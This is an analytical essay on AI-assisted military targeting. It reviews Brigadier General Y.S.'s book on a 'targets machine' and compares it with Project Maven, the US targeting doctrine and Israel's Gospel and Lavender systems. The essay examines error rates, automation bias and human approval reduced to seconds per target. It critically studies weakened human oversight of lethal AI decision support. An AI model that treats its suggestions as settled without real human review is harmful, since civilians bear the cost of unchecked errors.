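# "The Human-Machine Team" by Brigadier General Y.S. and military doctrine on AI-assisted targeting

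## The book and its case for a machine that finds targets

*The Human-Machine Team* (2021), by Brigadier General Y.S., is a book about artificial intelligence in national security. Its author, an Israeli intelligence officer, wrote it during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington, D.C., and eBookPro of Tel Aviv published it. It is 163 pages long (Ellison, 2026, *Book Review The Human–Machine Team*). Most of it is advice to managers on how to organise data, set up new units and work with technology companies. Chapter 3 describes a "targets machine", a machine-learning system that suggests new targets from many kinds of data. He imagines such a system, working with human analysts, producing 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 more on each day of fighting.

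In military usage, a target is a person, place or object that a military has put forward for possible attack. Naming a target is not yet a decision to strike it. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, and the targets machine belongs near the start. It is an AI decision support system, meaning software that analyses data and offers findings or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Some systems can also act, either only after a person approves (a human in the loop) or while a person watches and can stop them (a human on the loop). Human-machine teaming is a looser term for dividing a task between people and machines so that each does what it does better, and it leaves open how much say the person keeps.

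### The author

Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, in February 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unit 8200 commander resigns*. His name was not public until April 2024, when the Guardian identified him as both the unit's commander and the book's author. The New Republic's *Israeli Spy Chief Accidentally Blows Cover with Amazon Self-Publishing* reports that the edition on Amazon led to a private Google account in his name, with a unique ID and links to maps and calendar profiles, and that several sources confirmed the authorship to the Guardian. His first name also appears in the book itself, in a contact address on the copyright page that begins with "Yossi" and in a literature review entry that points to a file on the desktop of a user called "yossi".

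Five months later, on 12 September 2024, he told the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, that he was resigning, and took full responsibility for the unit's part in the intelligence failure before the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The attack killed around 1,200 people by Israeli tallies, according to *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'* (Connor, 2025). On 23 November 2025 a new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, removed Sariel and other senior officers from reserve duty after a committee had reviewed the army's own inquiries into the attack. Sariel missed the meeting, citing his schedule, so Zamir told him by phone. He replied that he had already taken responsibility and had not meant to stay in the reserves, according to Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7, removing southern, intel and ops chiefs*, which spells his name Sharel. The Media Line's *IDF Chief Removes, Censures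 Senior Commanders in October 7 Accountability Review* described the dismissals as largely symbolic, since several of the officers had already resigned. Sariel's resignation and removal both concerned the intelligence failure rather than his ideas about targeting.

The latest works he cites date from February 2019, so he probably wrote most of the book before he took over the unit. The book records what one senior officer wanted to build and is not evidence of what Israel later used in Gaza. It is also not a technical work. Its footnotes rely heavily on popular books about business and technology, and some still contain an editor's queries.

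### A partner who disagrees

The book's premise is that people and machines should divide the work. Brigadier General Y.S. writes that a machine can draw new information out of large bodies of data better than people can, but it does not understand context, has no feelings or ethics, and cannot think "out of the box". People have those qualities but cannot get through the data. In chapter 1 he rejects both the view that machines will replace human beings and the view that AI is only more mathematics. He thinks a machine might one day lay out the options even for a decision about going to war, but a human brain would still have to choose.

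Sariel calls the combination of human and machine "super-cognition" and uses chess as his example. He supposes that if Garry Kasparov had teamed up with the computer that beat him, the pair would never again have lost to a person, a computer or another such pair. He cites no games played by a human-computer team.

Sariel models the partnership on havruta (Aramaic for "companionship"), the Jewish practice of studying texts with a partner. He retells a story from the Talmud about Rabbi Yohanan, the head of an academy, who studied for years with a former gang leader named Reish Lakish. When Reish Lakish died, the academy's cleverest student took his place, and Yohanan soon said that he wanted to die. Reish Lakish had met every new idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong, and the two then had to work out something better. The student instead gave 24 reasons why each idea was right, which produced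 no new knowledge.

It is hard to find a machine in the book that meets this demanding standard. According to Chapter 1, AI cannot think together with others in "mutual learning". The targets machine makes suggestions but never gives an analyst reasons against them, and the analyst is never required to look for any. The human reviewer would therefore have to play the part of Reish Lakish, and would need the time and standing to object. A reviewer who mostly confirms the machine's suggestions is in the same position as the student.

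When he resigned, Sariel said that his unit had gathered and passed on detailed information about Hamas's plans, but that it "failed to shatter the basic intelligence and military assumptions" of the unit or its partners, as quoted in Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024). By that account, collecting more data would not have been enough.

### Why so many targets

The case for speed starts from wars that Israel ended without a clear win. In 2006 Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement, fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel in 33 days. By the time Sariel wrote, it had more than 100,000, with launchers hidden in towns and villages. His theory of victory is that an enemy whose situation gets worse every day will want to stop as soon as possible, so the army must hit more of the right targets day after day. Aircraft and guided missiles can hit them, but the supply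 of targets falls short. Analysts prepare most targets before the war, and within weeks or months the military no longer knows which are still valid. Once fighting begins, many change at once.

Brigadier General Y.S. wants "targets in context", meaning tens of thousands of hidden launchers, each with current information on whether fighters are manning it and whether the military can hit it without harming civilians. He therefore presents the machine as a way to find targets more precisely as well as in greater numbers. He introduces the figures of 80,000 and 1,500 here with the word "imagine", and does not derive them from a count of launchers or from a trial.

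### How the targets machine works

The instructions in chapter 3 follow the usual order of a machine-learning project. The first step is to collect images, mobile phone data, social media connections, phone contacts, and information on the battlefield and the population. The more data there is and the more varied it is, the better. Engineers then have to store it in a form that lets a machine read it and link items together. Brigadier General Y.S. thinks this is the hardest part, and he blames bad data for many failed projects.

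The next step is to build the model, which relies on features, the traits from which the machine draws conclusions. A few can be strong features, based on classified data, that tie a piece of information to a location. Others are weak individually but useful by the hundreds or thousands. Y.S.'s examples of weak features are being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new mobile phone every few months and changing address often. He advises combining both kinds and building the model with a control group of targets that the military already knows for certain. Analysts can do this work themselves or leave part of it to a machine.

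All three of those examples describe people, although the machine's stated job is to find launchers. Chapter 7 suggests how he connected the two. He writes that targeting an enemy starts with marking a location and then looking at the people in it, while stopping a terrorist attack starts with the person. On that reading, the personal traits are used to find places. They are still weak evidence, because a relative or a journalist may share a chat group with a Hezbollah member, and families who flee fighting often change address.

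In training, the developers repeatedly run the model on the data and correct it, for instance when it relies too heavily on patterns in pictures. They then evaluate it on new data. Sariel writes that the fit is never complete and that "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough". The developers can then tune the model by giving more weight to features that worked well. The last step is prediction. Sariel follows the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in using the word to mean filling in missing information about the past, present or future. The machine uses its data on Lebanon and Hezbollah to suggest new places where launchers may be hidden.

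He never defines "match", and the number of errors depends on the definition. If it means the share of suggestions that are right, then 20 to 30% are wrong, which is between 16,000 and 24,000 of the 80,000 targets and between 300 and 450 of each day's 1,500. If it means the share of known targets that the model finds, the number of false alarms is unknown, and it can be large when real targets are rare. For example, a hypothetical model that finds 80% of 10,000 launchers and wrongly flags 1% of a million ordinary buildings produces 8,000 true suggestions and 10,000 false ones. However, his remark is about whether a model is good enough to continue with. He does not propose bombing based on its suggestions alone, and the people who check them would have to catch the errors.

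Sariel also recognizes that war is difficult for machine learning, which works from past examples, because each war is a unique event in which the enemy behaves in new ways and tries to confuse the machine. He proposes building models on the data about the adversary, which keeps accumulating, rather than on earlier wars. That should help more with targets prepared in peacetime than with the 1,500 targets a day, which depend on what the enemy does after the fighting starts.

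### People as judges and as the bottleneck

Brigadier General Y.S. argues that people are the obstacle to producing 80,000 targets. By his account, thousands of investigators would need years to produce them, and during a war no number of staff could produce enough in a day. He finds "a human bottleneck for both locating the new targets and decision-making to approve" them, and promises that a team of machines and investigators can "blast the bottleneck wide open".

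This is easy to accept for locating targets. Searching is slow, and a machine that took it over could leave analysts more time for each candidate. Approval is different, because people would have to apply the context and ethics that Sariel assigns to them at that stage. At 1,500 targets a day, a single queue must clear slightly more than one a minute, day and night. An army can keep up by adding reviewers, spending less time on each target or handing part of the judgement to the machine, and Sariel does not say which he has in mind. He writes that the results are "mutual decisions" and not "machine decisions", and adds in half a sentence that the team helps monitor ethical issues, without explaining how. The word "mutual" also leaves unclear whether a person must approve each target before anything happens, which is what a human in the loop is supposed to guarantee.

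His advice on staffing adds to the doubt. In chapter 8 he calls for new units to produce targets from big data but proposes none to review them. He expects that machines could take over more than half of cross-checking, which means testing one piece of information against another, within a few years. Within five years, they could do more than 80% of the tasks of analysts who listen to recordings or study images. In chapter 7 he urges every organisation to try to double its automated functions each year. He did not want analysts to disappear, and says in chapter 3 that their importance has grown, but he gives figures only for output and automation, not for checking.

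The book shows the role of human judgement most clearly in a case study about terrorism. In October 2015, Israel faced a series of attacks by individuals with knives or cars, some of whom had not known a day earlier that they would attack. In the procedure Sariel describes, people first set the limits and supply characteristics of past attackers. People and machines then work out the characteristics of potential attackers together. The machine searches the data and lists suspects, and people check the names and decide how to act. He writes that this helped to prevent "tens of lone-wolf terror attacks every month".

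Of the three case studies in chapter 3, this is the only one that he reports as work already done, and his account as an insider is some evidence. But he doesn't say how many people the machine flagged, how many of those it flagged wrongly, or how many attacks it missed. It is also hard to establish that someone who would not have decided until that morning was going to attack at all. Even if the claim is right, it transfers poorly to air strikes, because the authorities can question a suspect and release him if they find nothing, but no such check is possible after a missile has landed.

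The other references to ethics are brief. Chapter 4 ends with questions about law and about taking lives based on AI, which Sariel does not answer. Chapter 5 gives a machine that attacks "for its own reasons" as an example from a remote future, alongside a car that refuses to drive its owner to work. Sariel does not mention the nearer possibility that people will approve whatever the machine suggests without checking it. A footnote cites Paul Scharre's *Army of None* on whether autonomous weapons can be safe. The epilogue is personal and covers learning English, his nine-year-old daughter's remark that AI was "not so interesting", and the year in Washington.

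Sariel traces the term "teaming" to a 2016 White House report on AI, and he credits James Keagle, his adviser at the National Defense University, with suggesting that he build the book around teaming.

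## Project Maven and human-machine teaming in US doctrine

The Pentagon was working on a similar problem before Sariel wrote his book. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo that set up Project Maven, a programme that applied AI first to military imagery and later to targeting. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general in the Pentagon's intelligence office, directed the project, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it from day to day. At first they wanted only software that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage from the campaign against Islamic State, leaving analysts to work out what those objects meant.

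Google was one of the companies working on Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking it to leave the project. They objected to helping with war at all, not to any fault in the software. In June Google said it would not renew its contract. Maven continued with other companies, and Palantir, a data analysis firm, later built the project's best-known product.

The episode is awkward for some of Sariel's advice. In chapter 4 he writes that security organisations typically get about 20% of their products and capabilities from outside companies, and need to raise this to 80% to succeed in the digital revolution. He presents this as a change the military has to make in its own culture, but Google's employees showed that companies can also refuse to take part.

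The Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the project, labels video, but it also gathers many other kinds of data in one place for headquarters staff and helps them act on it. *Beyond Targeting*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the first experiment by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of military headquarters, had licences for it.

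### From finding a target to striking it

Joint targeting in the US military follows a kill chain of six steps, which the Modern War Institute at West Point lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing a possible target, and fixing means establishing where it is. AI speeds up both steps. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), more than 179 data feeds now flow into the Maven Smart System. These feeds also help staff track moving targets.

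At the target step, staff choose what to strike and with which weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that such software can alert an officer to likely threats, suggest an order of priority and name the units best able to engage. After the officer decides, it can write the target assignment in the correct format and send it to the unit that will fire. Staff then use new imagery and reports to help assess the result.

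The formal human decision therefore falls between the target and engage steps, when a commander approves a strike. People make smaller decisions before that, such as which detections deserve a closer look, and the software influences those decisions by ranking some detections above others. Sariel praises Google for giving answers so good that nobody reads the second page of results, and he wants intelligence work to follow the same approach. This would save analysts a great deal of time, but a report that a building is now a clinic may be ranked too low for anyone to read, and the commander would then approve the strike without having seen it.

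The best argument for the software is that large human staffs also make terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite careful procedures and plenty of people. A machine does not get tired, and it can compare a proposed target with far more records than any analyst could read. But in the Belgrade case, US databases still had the embassy at its old address, so a machine that relied on them would have made the same mistake more quickly.

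### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for the Maven Smart System is that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had developed its methods in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analysed the system together and presented the result by 2024. The 2026 brief that repeats the figure also comes from CSET, so it is not independent confirmation.

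The comparison measures labour, but does not give either team's error rate or the time a person spent on each target. The staff in 2003 were also supporting a real invasion, while the corps in 2022 was not at war. Communications, sensors and weapons all improved in the intervening 19 years, so AI cannot account for all of the difference in labour.

Some of the saving is probably real and harmless. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe these systems as connecting directly with older software so that nobody has to type the same information in twice. The military lost little by doing without the other 1,980 people if most of them were copying data between systems, but it lost a safeguard if many of them were checking each other's work, and the headline figure doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

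Faster targeting also moves the bottleneck. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units firing at the new pace will quickly run out of ammunition unless the army also speeds up resupply. Air strikes are limited by the joint air tasking cycle, the process for planning each day's sorties, which still takes 72 hours. Sariel's plan for removing the bottleneck deals with producing and approving targets, and he says much less about whether the rest of the army could keep up.

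### Operation Epic Fury

The United States used these tools in 2026 in Operation Epic Fury, a major campaign against Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude from news reports and public statements by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, that AI helped make the fast pace of targeting possible. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media, the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. These capacity figures don't show how many targets commanders approved or struck, or how many of the system's suggestions were right.

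Bateman and Manson (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, presented the campaign as the first full-scale AI war that the United States had fought. They said that key details, including which decisions the military was automating, remained largely hidden from the public.

On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on X that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and on when to shoot it. He added that AI tools could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. An official quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* similarly said that people remain responsible for evaluating the machine's recommendations.

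There is no good reason to think Cooper's statement was false, but it covers only who decides. A commander makes the final decision whether they examine a target for an hour or approve it at a glance, and the statement does not cover how much time that person has or what evidence they look at.

### What the doctrine says

Doctrine is a military's official guidance on how its forces should operate. The US had detailed rules for choosing targets well before the current wave of AI. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual from May 2016 on how to identify and approve targets. The manual warns, in bold type, that carelessness at this stage can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. The US position is better on this point than the book's, which asks for thousands of targets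 but has no comparable procedure for checking them.

Officials were already rethinking the human role in that process before Epic Fury. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a government symposium that people could no longer expect to approve each decision an autonomous system makes. He added that someone would always be accountable. At the same event, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions.

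The Air Force issued Doctrine Note 25-1, on artificial intelligence, in April 2025. *Accelerating Decision Making Through Human Machine Teaming*, an article from the service's Air University, sets out the military reasoning behind teaming. Algorithms handle large, varied and fast-moving data well, but struggle with anything beyond the data they learned from. People can make decisions in new and uncertain situations, but cannot process that much data.

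The largest change came in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, its main targeting doctrine. It has not released the text, but Manson reported on it for Bloomberg in June. Wondrasek (2026) writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* that the document includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and presents them as the next stage after today's human-in-the-loop systems. Wondrasek concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

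The quoted words do not go that far. An AI system could initiate a drone search, a proposal to add a building to a target list, or a strike, and the risks of each are very different. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), also based on Bloomberg's report, describes a narrower role, in which AI could start certain steps of the process under a person's supervision. For those steps, the person would move from being in the loop to on the loop. The public does not know whether the steps include firing a weapon, which is the most important question about the new doctrine.

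The Pentagon's replies do not settle that question. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, but that statement covers only the tools in use now, and the doctrine describes systems that might come later. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the revision took several years of work and drew on lessons from various operations. Army brigades and divisions use a different targeting method, D3A (decide, detect, deliver, assess), and the Modern War Institute considers the place of AI in it underdeveloped in doctrine.

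### How the book compares

Project Maven and "The Human-Machine Team" addressed slightly different problems. Work's team had more video than it could watch and wanted to know what was in it. Sariel's theory of victory required more targets, and he wanted a machine to supply them. The difference matters because a tool for reading data can succeed by showing that there is nothing to attack, while a targets machine is meant from the start to meet a quota. The Maven Smart System has since moved much closer to Sariel's problem of finding more targets.

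The two divide work between people and machines in almost the same way. The Air University article closely resembles the book's opening pages, where Sariel gives big data to the machine and context to people. Both also regard data as the hard part. In the US case, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that information locked in individual units' slides and spreadsheets is a bigger obstacle than software.

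There is less agreement about how humans and machines should communicate. Sariel's ideal is a study partner who answers every idea with reasons against it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that efforts to make algorithms explain their reasoning produce ineffective teams, and that soldiers do better when they learn to recognise patterns in the machine's behaviour by instinct. Relying on instinct may work well for a pilot with a robotic wingman, but it is poorly suited to approving targets, because a commander may later have to explain why a strike was justified, and instinctive judgements are hard to explain in writing.

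The book and US commanders differ most, at least in public, on who should approve targets. Sariel counts approval as part of the human bottleneck, while US commanders say they will keep that decision. But American writing has also presented people as an obstacle. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* predicts that forces will be drawn towards "minotaur" warfare, in which machines direct people, because speed brings an advantage and human involvement comes to look like a limiting factor. It accepts that this may be appropriate at lower levels of command and objects only at the strategic level. If the revised doctrine lets AI start more of the steps, US practice will move even closer to the book.

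Manson's US figure of 5,000 targets a day is more than three times the 1,500 that Sariel asked his readers to imagine. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Sariel meant new targets and Manson described targets processed, but Sariel's figure no longer looks far-fetched.

Some of this likeness comes from shared sources. Besides the 2016 White House report, Sariel credits two American business books from 2018 as deep influences, Thomas Malone's *Superminds* and *Human + Machine* by Paul Daugherty and James Wilson. Chapter 6, on what other countries can learn from the United States, draws on the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. ExecutiveGov reported that the Pentagon set up the center in 2018 to provide common standards, reusable technology and shared data. The chapter does not name Maven, but the center was closely connected to it. DefenseScoop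 identifies Shanahan, who had directed Maven, as the center's first director. The vocabulary of teaming was also in circulation at the time. In December 2018 General Joe Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called teaming a critical element of the competition, according to The Sociable's *'Man-machine teaming' is a 'critical element' in AI competition with China*.

The traceable influence therefore runs from the United States to the book. The book could not have shaped the origins of the Maven Smart System, because the XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020 and the book came out in 2021. There is also no evidence that later US doctrine drew on the book. The targets machine and the Maven Smart System are probably alike because the two militaries had similar data, similar technology and the same wish to strike faster.

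### "We have no choice"

The two share an argument about competition. In his preface, Sariel urges nations and organisations to start adopting AI at once, writing "We have no choice!" In chapter 3, he warns that Russia and China both plan to lead the world in AI, and quotes Vladimir Putin's remark to students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He also worries that an enemy could get ahead simply by buying AI, because the best of it is in the private sector.

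American versions of the argument are more specific about speed. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, published a proposal for "human-machine collaborative battle networks" that would work at close to machine speed and make better decisions faster than any adversary. Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general, told Schogol of the military news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were trying to replace humans with AI, while the United States was not. If he is right, a military that waits for a person's approval could lose to one that does not. This is a serious argument, particularly for missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether people live.

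Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, offers the best reply in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It accepts that autonomy has military benefits, but argues that autonomy is most likely to fail in the same situations that make it seem necessary. Developers train AI models on examples, and a model that works in one place can give confident but wrong answers in another. A war against a major power would be full of things that no model had been trained on. Operators under pressure would also be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and there would be no time for a person to step in.

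The reply applies most strongly to weapons that act by themselves, which the Maven Smart System does not. But competition gives a military a reason to remove whatever slows it down, and once the machine has found the targets, the slowest remaining step is human approval. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the choice to CNN as "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors", and thought the current approach was to sprint.

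The argument also fits the actual uses poorly. Sariel's targets machine is for a war with Hezbollah, which has much AI of its own only in a scenario he sets in 2035. The United States used its system at scale against Iran. Neither enemy was about to win a race to produce targets, so the attacker had more choice about its pace than the slogan implies.

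## Whether human review can keep up with machine-made targets

Critics of AI-assisted targeting argue that when targets arrive quickly and in bulk, human approval becomes a formality. Ben Daniel (2026) makes this case in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. If an army can approve targets in seconds, he writes, a human signature on each strike "tells us remarkably little" about who is dying, why, or on what scale. He also objects that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time, so every strike can pass while the total number of deaths becomes enormous. Giving reviewers more time with each file would not fix this, because each reviewer would still see only one file.

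Supporters reply that people have more time to think when a machine does the searching. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force says AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". Faster analysis might also protect civilians. A former military leader told the NZ Herald that Israeli software found tiny changes in years of satellite images, such as signs of a rocket launcher buried in farmland, and cut a week's work to 30 minutes. This example helps the supporters' case because few people live next to a launcher in a field.

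Both sides accept that the machine saves time. They disagree about what an army then does with it.

### How many officers a proper check would take

Sariel's figure of 1,500 new targets a day can be used to estimate roughly how many officers review would require. At 20 seconds per target, review would take 8.3 hours a day, or about one officer on an eight-hour shift. At 10 minutes per target it would take 250 hours, or about 32 officers, and at an hour per target it would take 188 officers.

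That is not many people for a military that can strike on such a scale. It is less than a tenth of the 1,980 people that the US XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly did without when it adopted Maven. In an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, described the military's targets division, which dates from 2019, as a unit of "hundreds of officers and soldiers". Israel therefore had staff to draw on, and the length of the check is partly a staffing choice.

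Militaries can only partly choose whether human review keeps up with machine-made targets, because they may run out of fresh information before they run out of officers to review it. An hour spent on a file adds little if the file holds one old phone record, and no air force can keep a drone over each of 1,500 houses at once.

### What an 80% match leaves for the reviewer

The 80% match that Sariel considered good enough can still leave reviewers with mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of 100,000 buildings hide launchers and that a model correctly classifies 80% of each kind of building. It flags 800 of the launcher sites but also 19,800 of the 99,000 ordinary buildings, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to classify more than 99% of the ordinary buildings correctly.

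A careful reviewer would reject about 24 of every 25 suggestions on a list like this. At 10 minutes per suggestion, reviewing the whole list would take almost 430 eight-hour shifts. Published accounts of Israel's systems don't give the share of suggestions that reviewers reject, which would reveal a lot about whether their approval is a meaningful check.

### The Gospel

The Israeli military has acknowledged using the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to strike. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson said the system produces targets "at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official said it allowed precise strikes with minimal damage to non-combatants.

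+972 Magazine spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community that month. One former officer said a person reviews the targets before each attack but need not spend long on them. A source who had worked in the targets division said the staff followed a checklist, and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The NZ Herald describes a more formal process, in which an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank. These accounts are compatible, because the analyst and the officer could each review a target quickly.

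Kochavi said the machine produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the military had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. But the pace of Israel's strikes did not simply follow the machine's output. The daily rates below are the totals that +972 Magazine collected, divided by the number of days.

| Israeli campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
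| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021, when it was already using the machine to generate targets, than in 2012. The rate tripled only in 2023, when the government wanted a much larger campaign. Ben Daniel retells the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Halevi reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets."

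Ben Daniel concludes that AI supplied the means for killing on a scale that Israel's leaders already intended. The story describes a prime minister who was ready to bomb without any targets, which supports the claim about intent better than the claim about means. AI probably mattered most for keeping up the pace of the bombing. In 2014 and 2021, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks at 100 to 200 strikes a day, but it did not run out in 2023.

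### Lavender

Abraham's *Lavender*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. By their account, the Lavender system learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People above a chosen score went on a list of potential targets, which held about 37,000 names at its peak.

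About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender was right about membership of Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., described himself as "a stamp of approval" and said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

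B. also said that he did dozens of these checks a day, but even sixty would take only 20 minutes. He had other work, including estimating civilian deaths, but the number of targets cannot explain why each check was so short. Another officer gave a more convincing reason, that a junior militant was not worth the "manpower and time". On this evidence, the army had time to review these targets for longer and chose not to.

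The 90% figure is more useful than Sariel's "match" because it measures the share of flagged people the machine marked correctly. Across 37,000 names, it implies 3,700 mistakes. The real number may have been higher, because B. said officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, which at times brought in police and civil defence workers. Accuracy measured on a sample from a stricter list does not establish the accuracy of a looser one. Checking that a target was a man also could not catch the error B. considered most common, a Hamas member giving his phone to a son or brother. But the army did not strike everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

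The officers' accounts do not fully agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war and widened the bombing some weeks later. Officers in different operation rooms may have seen different things.

### The denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This does not contradict B.'s account, because he described what he did rather than what the directives required.

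The IDF also said that it does not use AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That is harder to accept, because the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described such a system in a 2023 lecture, footage of which Abraham obtained. Yoav said that it finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and that it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He stressed that people make the decisions. The system may not have been Lavender, which the officers said the army developed for the current war.

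Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the Israeli military's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

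David Kovar, an outside expert with US defence contracts, later gave his opinion in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to confirm that targets were legitimate. Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for *NAZA*, a documentary named after the military's acronym for collateral damage. The film is not fully independent confirmation of the Lavender story, because Abraham reported both and had already published some of the soldiers' testimony.

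The day after the film's premiere, the IDF rejected its allegations and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reports a fuller reply in which the military denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignoring the results of strikes. The soldiers had a good reason to ask for anonymity, since they feared retaliation, but the public must now decide whom to believe without knowing who the witnesses are or seeing the military's files, which it will not open.

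One officer's testimony in the film complicates the critics' argument about speed, because he already had the information that a longer review is supposed to provide. He told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway.

### The machine's list and the commanders' rules

A system such as Lavender generates suggested targets, and commanders decide whether and where to attack them, with which bomb, and how many civilians may die. Abraham reports that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Officers bombed men at home because the men were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones. By comparison, the US general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign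 against Islamic State the limit on civilian deaths for a low-level commander was typically zero.

The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and never attacks when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. It also says most of its munitions are precision-guided, and it denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rules matter. Suppose an army bombs 100 houses, each containing ten civilians and one man the machine has marked as a target, and everyone inside dies. If the machine is 90% accurate, ten of the marked men are also civilians, so 1,010 civilians die. With a perfect machine, those ten men and the 100 people living with them would have survived, but the other 900 civilians would still have died.

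Lavender also played a part in this example. The commanders' rule permitting strikes on every junior militant created the demand for a long list of targets, but such a rule is of little use to an army that cannot name them. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and Lavender made it possible to produce the list.

Software also affected how commanders applied the limits. According to the officers, a program took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had gone, a house of ten counted as five. Under a limit of five, that house would pass whether it was empty or still held all ten people. The officers said that the army did not watch the houses to check. In one case the target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force had seven hours to check again before it bombed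 the building at 3 a.m. He had moved elsewhere by then, but two other families with children were inside.

### Automation bias and the Air Force's experiments

B.'s account closely matches automation bias. He and his colleagues checked Lavender's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time. But he also described this as the protocol, so inattention alone does not explain it. Training officers to be more sceptical does little good if their orders do not require them to look at the evidence.

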